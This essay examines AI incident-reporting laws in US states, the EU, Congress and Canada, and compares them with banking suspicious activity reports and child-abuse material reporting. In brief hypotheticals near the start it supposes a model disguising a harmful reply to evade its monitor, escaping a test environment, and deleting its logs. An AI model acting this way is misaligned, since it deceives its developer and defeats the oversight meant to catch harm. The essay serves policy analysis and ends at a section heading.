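Suppose a user asks a frontier model how to make a toxin. The model explains one difficult step and then refuses to continue. The monitor flags the exchange, and a reviewer confirms that the step would have been useful to an attacker. The company bans the user, and nobody is hurt.

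The developer doesn't have to report this in California, New York or Illinois. The laws there cover theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which happened here.

Even an attack might not have to be reported, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an attack poisoned ten people, the developer could argue that the harm was below this threshold, and a prosecutor could answer that it still came from a catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the risk from explaining a difficult step would not count if the step was in a chemistry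 textbook.

The answer could change if the model had disguised its reply to evade the monitor. That might count as deception of the developer, the only reporting trigger that requires no harm, if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The user would have received the same help either way, but the model would have acted against its developer only if it had disguised the reply.

The state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A user who tells a chatbot about a plan to shoot someone tomorrow does not create a critical safety incident, so this rule doesn't require the developer to report the threat.

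Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must directly or indirectly lead to one of the listed harms, so the toxin exchange is not reportable there either. The European definition is much broader than the American ones once somebody has been hurt, because a single death can be enough. If a companion chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide and the user died, a provider that followed the Code of Practice would have to report its model's involvement within ten days. California would require a report of the same death only if the developer had lost control of the model or another trigger applied.

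The FRONTIER Act's July text would cover some near misses. A model that broke out of its test environment would probably count as a loss of control, even if it did no damage. The toxin exchange probably would not, since the model was answering a user in the ordinary way, although the text left the meaning of "loss of control" open enough that someone could argue otherwise. A separate House bill might come closer to covering the exchange. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), it would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, and a confirmed case of useful help with a toxin is evidence of such a capability.

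The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would rely less on the company to report. Under the MONITOR Act, an official might discover the weakness before approving the model for release. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator working inside the company might learn of the flag without waiting for a report.

Requiring harm before a company must report makes sense, because raw flags would overwhelm any office that received them all. But the toxin exchange is more than a raw flag, since a reviewer has read it and found that the safeguards failed. An official who could compare such failures at several companies might notice a new jailbreak spreading before anyone used it to hurt people, but under the state laws the official may hear about it only afterwards.

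Large developers must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this requirement. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promised in its framework to tell the state about confirmed safeguard failures would have to do so. The risk of a fine also gives a careful lawyer a reason to advise against making that promise.

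SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but nobody has to have been hurt. A safety engineer could therefore be protected for reporting a problem that the company had no duty to report.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would and would not require

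The text of Bill C-34 has not changed since its first reading on June 10, 2026, as the committee's amendments are not due until the new year. Its chatbot rules apply to publicly accessible AI systems that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy. These rules probably cover general chatbots as well as companion apps.

Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human.

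Section 51 would make some automatic examination of conversations unavoidable, because an operator can't refer users to a crisis service without a monitor that recognizes what they have expressed. This is true even though the bill also contains a provision headed "Proactive search of content not required". The monitor could reasonably have a low threshold, because an unwanted message about a helpline does little harm. But section 51 would not require the operator to report even a correct flag to anyone else. If a user announced a plan to attack a school, the operator would have to refer them to a crisis service but would not have to warn the school or the police.

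Section 53 is about the chatbot's own behaviour. Operators must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that it will:

- pose as a human being or otherwise deceive users about being an AI system
- pose as a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, and give advice on that basis
- use manipulative engagement techniques to build an emotional attachment that may encourage a user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality
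- encourage self-harm, suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone

The government could add other behaviours by regulation. The rule on manipulation fits the case of the woman who skipped her sister's birthday dinner much better than Article 5 of the EU AI Act does, because it requires only that the attachment "may encourage" withdrawal, without proof of significant harm. The operator must reduce the risk of such behaviour but doesn't have to report each instance.

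Section 58 requires each operator to submit a "digital safety plan" to the new Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. If the operator did notify the police, the plan must also give the number of notifications, the name of each agency and the circumstances.

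The words "if any" mean that an operator doesn't need to have criteria. An operator with a strict standard, such as "imminent and credible" danger, could keep it, but the Commission could then compare it with the bill's much lower standard of "reasonable grounds to suspect".

Operators would have to publish the plan, but the public version, unlike the Commission's, would have to leave out the circumstances of police notifications and anything else about them that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Both versions would have to exclude personal information.

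The number of notifications, like OpenAI's count of its referrals, would not show how many were justified, because the bill does not require operators to find out what happened afterwards. Operators also would not have to disclose how many cases their reviewers considered and dismissed.

The plan would contain some information about monitors, because each operator would have to assess how well its safety measures work and describe the indicators it used. It could choose recall or precision, or a more flattering indicator such as how rarely the monitor interrupts users. The operator would also have to count "flags", but in the bill that word means complaints from users, so the count would not include anything the company's own monitor marked.

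People who want companies to call the police more often can fairly object that the bill does too little. It would have made OpenAI disclose its criteria, so outsiders could have criticized them before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But it would not have required the company to refer the account it banned.

The June text gives only limited support to the opposite objection, that the bill will push companies to over-report. The opinion article in The Epoch Times pointed to fines of up to 3% of global revenue, but those are for breaking the bill's duties, which don't include making referrals. The pressure would be more indirect. After an attack, a company could cite 3,000 disclosed notifications for the year to argue that it had done its best, whereas only three would look careless. Companies might also feel obliged to exceed the Commission's guidance on when to contact the police.

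Section 52 could matter more than either side's argument about the present text. It requires operators to take any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill, seriously injure or harm themselves. This wording seems broad enough to allow a regulation requiring companies to notify the police. If so, the government could use a disclosure bill to compel referrals without returning to Parliament.

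Such a regulation would raise a constitutional question. In its *Charter Statement* on the bill, Canada's Department of Justice (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the main rights it engages. The American distinction between a duty to report and a duty to search could also matter, because section 51 would already make companies examine conversations. If they also had to report what they found, a court might well regard them as searching on the government's behalf.

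### What an authority can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public, who can use the same system. The office or the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public must rely on the office's anonymized yearly summaries, the first due in 2027.

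SB 53 gives the office no power to demand logs, question staff or order a company to withdraw a model. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. If a developer first files only a short paragraph that plays down what happened, the office can ask for more but cannot require it under the Act. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, but must first learn that there was an incident to report.

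New York's office starts with similar powers, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. It could therefore require a follow-up report explaining what went wrong. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and provide access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit covers the company's safety framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor might find an incident that the company never reported.

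The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents from a provider, evaluate its model and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw the model. A report to the AI Office can therefore start an investigation in which the company has to answer questions.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was an odd mixture of strong and weak powers. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as a national, risk-based framework, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) said its requirements varied with the size of the developer. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used the model only internally. The order could last 45 days at first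 and 90 days once final.

Critics objected that the bill required reports without giving anyone the power to investigate them. It included no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. A report had to include only the date of the incident, the reason it qualified and whether internal use was involved, with further details left to later regulations. The department would have had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell it when deciding whether to shut down a model. Officials who received an incident report did not have to pass it to the Secretary. Only the outside organizations that assessed the largest developers (roughly five companies) had to refer dangers within 72 hours.

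Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer, all three federal proposals would now set up evaluations of models, and none would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. Evaluations partly answer the criticism, because they would give the regulator evidence that did not come from the developer's own report. But they are a poor substitute for an investigation. An evaluator can test whether a model can delete its logs, but finding out why it did so on January 4 would require the company's records and the engineer's account. It is less clear whether the revised bill would let the regulator demand those.

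Congress may not settle the matter soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). For now, an American company that reports an incident will usually send the report to a state office that can read it and pass it on but can't make the company explain it.

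## Suspicious activity reports in banking

American banks have reported their customers to the government for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what compulsory reporting by AI companies might become. Since 1996 they have used the suspicious activity report (SAR), which they send to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Casinos, brokers, insurers and money-transfer businesses file SARs too. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the yearly total rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower but also rising count of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, with just over half coming from banks, savings associations and credit unions.

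### From an alert to an investigator's search

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,700 on Wednesday and $9,400 on Friday. If the owner had deposited more than $10,000 in cash in one day, the bank would have had to file a currency transaction report, even if it suspected nothing. Splitting up cash to avoid that report is called structuring, and it is a crime in itself.

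The bank's monitoring software detects the three deposits and raises an alert, banking's equivalent of a flag. An analyst can close the alert or open a case, in which staff review the account's records and may ask the customer about the money. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor describes this process as laborious.

The bank must file a SAR if the transactions add up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer is evading the reporting rules or committing certain other offences. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal regulators clarified that deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR (FinCEN, 2025). The restaurant may be depositing about $9,500 every two days because that is what it takes in. But if a teller remembers the owner asking how much cash the bank has to report, the bank has reason to suspect structuring.

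This is a low standard, since a bank can have reason to suspect something even when it thinks it unlikely. The bank then has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

The Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to file SARs, includes a safe harbour that protects them from civil liability to customers for filing. The bank also must not tell the customer about the SAR. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that a suspect who found out might destroy evidence, move the money or flee.

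The SAR goes into FinCEN's database, where it may sit for years before anyone searches for the owner's name. Investigators and officials at 464 federal, state and local agencies can use FinCEN's search tool, and they ran about 2.5 million searches in fiscal 2025. Some federal agencies have the data built into their own systems, which ran another 61.4 million searches.

When investigators have credible evidence that someone is laundering money or financing terrorism, FinCEN can also ask thousands of financial institutions whether that person has an account. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 people or companies, and the institutions returned about 64,000 matches. These requests name suspects investigators already have, so answering them doesn't require banks to judge which customers look suspicious.

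### Sixteen million alerts

For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed banks about their work in 2017. The participants reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or roughly one SAR for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that recorded inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to one. If that rate applied to all 640,000, investigators would have followed up about 26,000, or roughly one for every 600 alerts.

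The participants employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with these rules. In a later survey by the same group, banks reported that a SAR took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate. Critics of the official estimate say it leaves out much of the work of reviewing alerts and building cases. Filing 4.8 million SARs would take about 50,000 full-time workers at 21 hours each, or about 5,000 at FinCEN's estimate. The true number is probably in between, because banks have a reason to report a high figure and smaller filers may do less work on each SAR.

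European figures are also low. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in its 2017 analysis *From Suspicion to Action* that authorities further investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports.

Some of the other 90% or 96% of reports may still have been useful, since neither percentage measures usefulness. The American survey counts only inquiries that reached the bank. An investigator who finds everything they need in the SAR has no reason to call, and the American Bankers Association says that a bank typically hears nothing more after it files. The banks that record inquiries may also differ from those that don't.

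Investigators also use reports in bulk. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards. Investigators in those cases had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of 437 per case. The total includes currency reports as well as SARs. Most of these reports probably looked unimportant alone, and few can have led to a phone call. These were among the agencies' best cases, so the typical case surely draws on fewer reports.

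But this argument can justify any amount of reporting, because nobody can prove that a given report will never be useful. To show that 4.8 million SARs are better than 2 million, someone would need evidence that investigators would do noticeably worse with 2 million.

### What the government's figures show

FinCEN's strongest evidence comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, who searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main subject had at least one report on file. FinCEN also says that the cases recommended for prosecution over three years had a 98% conviction rate.

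These figures are less impressive than they look. Of the tax investigators' subjects, 66.8% had a currency report, but businesses that handle a lot of cash generate these automatically, so many honest restaurant owners have one too. The conviction rate would be informative only if FinCEN compared it with the rate in similar cases without any reports.

Of the tax investigations, 11.7% began with a report, usually a SAR. Without those reports, the investigations might not have happened, or might have happened later. FinCEN doesn't say how many SARs investigators had to read to find those cases.

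The FBI's figures suggest that only a small share of SARs may be useful in any one year. FinCEN lists about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or about 0.4% of the year's total, that included subjects of the FBI's five main programmes for financial and organized crime, corruption and terrorism. The useful share is at least 0.4%, because other agencies also use the database and some of the remaining SARs will matter in later years.

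FinCEN also surveyed users of its search tool. About 1,400 answered, and 91% of those who query the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether non-respondents differed from respondents. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that FinCEN presented the result as a measure of effectiveness when it measures only satisfaction, and that police will always value more information over less. That seems right, since the respondents didn't pay for the banks' 21 hours and weren't the customers whose accounts they searched.

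In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported an estimate that doubling the dollar thresholds for reporting would have cut currency reports by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%, so most SARs involve sums well above the minimum. The people GAO consulted had mixed views about doubling them. Banks' concern about how much anyone used SARs was one reason for a GAO study in 2009, and in 2024 GAO said that the government still needed a consistent way to track the outcomes of its efforts against illicit finance.

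The database clearly helps with some investigations, but after 30 years nobody has shown how much crime it prevents or how many of its reports are necessary. One direct test would be to hide a random sample of the weakest-looking SARs from routine searches and check a few years later how many investigations this had harmed.

### How fines can make reports worthless

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show why a bank might file too many reports and why this can leave the police knowing less. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

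The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may or may not be money laundering. Events happen in this order:

1. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that is usually right but sometimes wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report. It cannot see the signal.
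4. The government decides how hard to investigate. More effort makes it likelier to discover the truth but costs more.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for a needless report.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such transactions are laundering, and a signal is right 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The signal is high for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only high signals, it files 180 reports, and half of them are correct. Of the 820 transactions it doesn't report, only 10, or 1.22%, are laundering.

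The government's best response is to investigate transactions in proportion to the chance that they involve laundering. If it discovers the truth about 80% of reported transactions, it will discover the truth about only 1.95% of unreported ones, because they are much less likely to involve laundering.

Now take the bank's view of a transaction with a low signal. It will file a report anyway if

chance of laundering × chance that the government discovers it × fine > cost of filing

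The same reasoning applies in the earlier threshold formula for a company that pays only for misses. The chance of a fine is 1.22% × 1.95%, or about one in 4,200. If a report costs $50, a bank saves money by reporting every low-signal transaction once the fine exceeds about $210,000.

Above that level, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. The bank still knows which 180 look suspicious, but the government can no longer tell, because every transaction comes with the same report. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering falls to 10%, the rate among all transactions, which the government already knew without the reports.

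| Fine | Reports filed | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering cases discovered, out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Too low for the bank to monitor | 0 | n/a | 16 |
| Between the limits | 180 | 50% | 72 |
| Above $210,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 16 |

Very high fines therefore catch no more launderers than no fines, and they leave society worse off because the bank also pays to monitor and report everything. Takáts calls the rise and fall an "information Laffer curve", after the curve in tax theory that shows revenue falling when tax rates are very high.

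The model also implies that the fine should go down when the crime becomes more harmful. If laundering did a fifth more harm, the government would investigate everything a fifth harder. An unreported case would then be more likely to come to light, so the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would fall from $210,000 to $175,000. Legislators usually raise the fine instead, and Takáts thinks Congress made this mistake in the Patriot Act, the security law it passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

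### Lower fines and a fee for each report

The obvious remedy is to lower the fine, but not too far. If monitoring costs the bank $20 per transaction in the example, the bank will monitor only if the fine is at least about $16,500. If the fine is between $16,500 and $210,000, the bank monitors and reports only the transactions that look suspicious.

Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which makes a needless one cost something. Each extra report makes all the others slightly less informative, and a bank normally ignores this cost because it falls on the police. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole and still discourage weak reports. Another proposal is a period free of fines for banks that report well. (Takáts calls this a safe harbour too, but it would protect a bank from the regulator, whereas the existing one protects it from its customers.)

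A fee matters most when reports are cheap to write. Suppose software cut the cost of a report in the example from $50 to $1. The bank would then report everything once the fine passed $4,200, but monitoring would still be worthwhile only with a fine of at least about $11,500, so fines alone could not produce selective reporting. A fee of $49 per report would bring the bank's cost back to $50 and restore the old range of workable fines.

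### What the model leaves out

In the model, the government learns only that a report exists. Real SARs contain names, amounts, dates and a written account of what the bank noticed, and police can search them. If banks filed a SAR on every transaction, the government would have a copy of everyone's bank records. That would be a disaster for privacy, but the reports would still contain information.

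How much over-reporting hurts depends on how investigators use the database. An investigator who already suspects the restaurant owner can search for the name, and a million extra reports about other people won't get in the way much. But an investigator who doesn't yet have a suspect has to find one in the reports, and extra reports make that harder in the way Takáts describes. The tax investigators consult the database in nearly all their cases but start only about one case in nine from a report in it. They therefore seem to use it mainly to look up known suspects, and Takáts's model explains the less common use, finding new ones.

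Reports that lack useful facts can still spoil searches. A former investigator now at a law firm writes in Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that many SARs were based on cash activity, dollar thresholds or unusual but lawful behaviour, and often left out information critical to investigators.

The model also limits the bank's signal to high or low and fixes its precision. In practice, a bank facing a higher fine might buy better software or train its analysts, so the fine could improve reports as well as increase their number.

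Takáts found that American data were consistent with the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and the fines FinCEN itself imposed for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs banks filed annually rose by about 20,000 each year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 each year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions nevertheless fell after peaking in 1999, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level.

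This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence. It covers less than a decade in one country, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. The count also includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so it would leave out a drug-dealing conviction that a SAR helped to secure.

A better-controlled study from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that authorities had inspected with changes at banks they had not. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

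The two results can both be right. On Takáts's curve, more pressure helps up to a point, and Italian banks may not have reached that point. Inspections also differ from fines because inspectors can examine how a bank makes its decisions and criticize the bad ones. The Italian result is good evidence that pressure to report does not always produce noise, so an increase in reports is not necessarily a sign of crying wolf.

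### Defensive filing

In 2005, FinCEN worried that banks were becoming convinced they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. It called this defensive filing. More recently, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues described excessive and useless reporting as a crucial shortcoming that any design for anti-money-laundering rules tries to fix.

A bank officer who files a needless SAR on the restaurant owner faces no fine and probably no complaint, since the owner won't find out. If the officer decides not to file and the owner turns out to be laundering drug money, the case record will look terrible. The lack of feedback makes this worse, because a bank that never hears which SARs were useful can't learn to file fewer useless ones. The tax investigators are piloting a project to give banks more feedback.

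False reports can name even prominent people. Takáts mentions one that accused Bob Dole, a former majority leader of the US Senate, of money laundering.

Some companies instead report too little. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, found that 98% of the country's wealth management businesses submitted no suspicious matter reports, the local equivalent of SARs, in 2025. Three businesses filed nearly two-thirds of the sector's reports. A firm that doubts anyone will check on it can ignore the threat of a fine, so a country can have too many reports from its banks and almost none from another part of its financial system.

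### Closed accounts

A bank that suspects a customer can also close the account. AUSTRAC asked Australian banks to look more closely at tobacco retailers because of the large illegal tobacco trade. Many banks then filed more reports, and some "exited high risk customers" whose risks they could not manage. AUSTRAC welcomed this as a way of cutting criminals off from money.

Closing an account can also be the cheapest choice for the bank. FinCEN's guidance suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity about every 120 days, or three times a year. If each SAR took 21 hours, reporting on the restaurant owner would take the bank more than 60 hours a year. A small business account is unlikely to earn enough to cover that work, so the bank may close it even without thinking the owner is guilty.

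For an innocent owner, account closure is a much bigger loss than the report itself, which may only sit in a database. The closure is also hard to contest, because the bank can't reveal the SAR and may be afraid to say anything that hints at one. If the owner is guilty, they can try another bank, and the police may lose a useful way to track the money.

The US government has begun to respond to complaints about closures. An August 2025 presidential order targeted "debanking", the closing of accounts over customers' political, social or religious views. On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued a joint statement on how banks can talk to customers about suspicious activity without breaking SAR secrecy, including when they delay, restrict or close an account. Morrison Foerster points out that the statement changes no legal requirement but signals that regulators want banks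 to be more open with customers.

### Looser rules and cheaper reports

The October 2025 guidance removed some of the reasons to file defensively. Banks don't have to document a decision not to file, and if they choose to, a short statement is usually enough. Filing may previously have been easier for banks that expected to write a careful defence of every decision not to report. Banks also don't have to review a customer separately after filing a SAR, and the 120-day cycle is optional. FinCEN's announcement (2025) quoted a Treasury official who said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

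A rule proposed on April 7, 2026 would go further. FinCEN (2026) says the rule would judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness against illicit finance, "rather than mere technical compliance". According to the accounting firm BDO (2026), the government would reserve enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures. A bank that missed one launderer would then be much less likely to be fined. This is close to the lower fines that Takáts recommended, since reducing the chance of a fine has the same effect on a bank as reducing its size.

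Most bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN 30 days before taking significant action against a bank. The Federal Reserve left that requirement out of its version. The omission matters because banks have long complained that too many agencies can punish them for the same lapse.

The rule was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Large fines remain possible. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties across three cases in fiscal 2025.

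Reports are also becoming easier to write. Banks have used machine learning to pick out transactions for years, but they have recently begun using language models to write the reports as well. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports* says that officials from the regulator, AUSTRAC, met several banks to urge more care, according to industry sources, and reportedly reprimanded a major one in private. AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want a flood of low-quality reports with a lot of data but little intelligence value, and warned that banks might be filing in bulk simply to avoid penalties.

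Twenty-one hours of work is a heavy burden, but it makes a bank think before filing. In the case of the $1 report, a language model removes the burden, and it also removes that check unless the bank uses the time saved to investigate more carefully.

### Why a conversation is harder to report than a transaction

AI companies would probably face almost the same incentives as banks. A deployer would have even less reason than a bank to limit its reporting, because a language model can turn each flag into a neat report for a few cents.

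Unlike the bank in the example above, deployers already run monitors for their own purposes, so a law wouldn't need a fine large enough to persuade them to start. In that example, a fine of about $5,100, instead of $16,500, would be enough to make a bank that monitored anyway report its high signals. A legislature could therefore set quite a low penalty, although a deployer that disliked even this could still decide to monitor less.

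Investigators can check a vague suspicion against financial records, then build a case or drop it. They can compare the amounts and dates of a restaurant's deposits with its tax returns, its suppliers' invoices and the number of meals it could plausibly have sold. A transfer leaves a record with both the sender's and the recipient's bank. Banks can also legally share information with each other, and they mentioned doing so in over 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025.

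Very little of this information is available for the user who asked when the office car park empties, and no record shows whether the person was serious. A report on that user would also be a prediction, whereas a bank that reports structuring is reporting something that may already be a crime, because the offence is complete once the account owner has made the deposits.

Warnings about attacks are also more urgent than SARs. A bank has 30 days to file a SAR, and the report can still be useful five years later when an investigator looks up a name, but a warning about an attack may be useless after a day. The best-supported use of the SAR database is looking up people already under suspicion, which does little to prevent a shooting by someone the police don't yet suspect. To help prevent that shooting, a report has to work as a lead, and over-reporting damages that use most.

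SARs concern a bank's customers, so they also can't show whether a company would report that its own model had manipulated people. Regulators often need insiders to tell them about a bank's own failings. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) assesses the case for paying employees who expose serious breaches. The US has proposed awards of 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty when it exceeds $1 million.

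In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules against privacy objections. De Mello Barreto explains that it did so partly because the rules covered specific kinds of transactions and did not let the government see the records without legal process. Two years later the court held that customers generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they share with their bank, but more recently it has protected phone location records because they reveal so much about people's lives. De Mello Barreto expects that courts may demand stronger safeguards for conversations with AI than for bank records, and suggests limiting monitors to a few catastrophic dangers, barring police from using the data for anything else, and deleting it after a set period.

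The last of these safeguards would rule out a database like FinCEN's, which is valuable largely because many agencies can search old reports for new purposes. The Cato Institute already objects that the 63.9 million searches of financial reports should have required warrants. If the reports contained conversations, a tax investigator who looked up the restaurant owner might find old messages about a failing marriage, reported because a monitor misclassified despair as a threat.

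## Reports of child sexual abuse material

AI companies already send machine-detected material to an outside body because the law requires it. Since 1998, American law has required online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they find on their services, and chatbot companies now report alongside social networks. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year, more than four times the yearly number of SARs.

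### From an upload to the police

An online storage service can detect a known image of child sexual abuse by checking the image's hash, or digital fingerprint, against a list. Once the service has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires it to report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible and to keep the material for a year. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for a repeat offence, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*.

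The company decides what to put in the report. The report might include the picture, the account name and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) from which the man uploaded it, or almost nothing. In Senate testimony for NCMEC, Coffren (2025) pointed out that the law does not require companies to send timely, substantive or consistent information.

NCMEC tries to work out where the reported user is. Its analysts label new images with details such as the child's estimated age, and its software recognizes those images when they reappear. NCMEC then passes the report to the police. In the United States, it usually goes to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children, which can investigate it, hand it to local officers or close it. In 2025, 9% of reports concerned the United States and 77% involved users in other countries, because American companies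 have users worldwide. In the other 14%, NCMEC could not tell where the user was.

### Why known images are easier to recognize

Software that matches known images only has to establish that two files show the same picture, because people have already decided that the picture is illegal. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

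*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, describes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, so anyone can defeat it by resizing the picture. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar results for pictures that look alike, so it catches resized and compressed copies but occasionally matches two different pictures. With some perceptual hashes, the company can choose how close a match has to be, which is another form of threshold.

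Some companies use classifiers for uncatalogued pictures. The classifiers have to estimate whether the person shown is a child and whether the picture meets the legal definition. That definition includes "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, and a family photo of a baby in the bath can look much like a picture composed to arouse an adult. Text is even harder to classify, because what reads as a sexual conversation with a child could be a crime in progress, a scene from a novel or role-play between adults.

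A chatbot company can use hashes to check pictures that users upload, but a picture its own model has just generated is new, so its hash won't be on any list.

### A million false reports from Amazon

The accuracy of matching depends on its threshold. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. It removed everything that might be known CSAM and filed 1,098,047 reports. People later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 were correct.

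Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold to miss as little as possible. That was reasonable for cleaning training data, since wrongly discarding a harmless picture does almost no harm. But Amazon then reported everything it had discarded. Section 2258A sets a fine for knowingly failing to report but none for reporting too much, so the law gave Amazon little reason to use a stricter threshold for its reports.

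The false positive rate was very low. If "billions" means at least two billion, the scan wrongly flagged at most about 0.055% of harmless items. This is close to the 0.05% in the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion exchanges a day, and the result was similar, with about one report in 250 correct.

NCMEC could not see the mistake, because the reports included neither the files nor their hashes. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, explains that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, although Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on the form. NCMEC counted 485,000 reports related to AI in the first half of 2025, of which 380,000 came from Amazon. Journalists and politicians took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it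 had only just learned about the false positives.

According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make these reports actionable. A warning that police could not act on the reports did not tell NCMEC that most of them were wrong. Amazon has since retracted the false reports, which made up about 5% of all the reports NCMEC received in 2025.

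The errors probably did little direct harm to innocent people because the reports named no suspects, but a chatbot company that forwarded unreviewed flags would be reporting its users.

### OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold in a year

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of CyberTipline reports it has made. The figures for early 2024 come from TechStory, and the later ones come from OpenAI.

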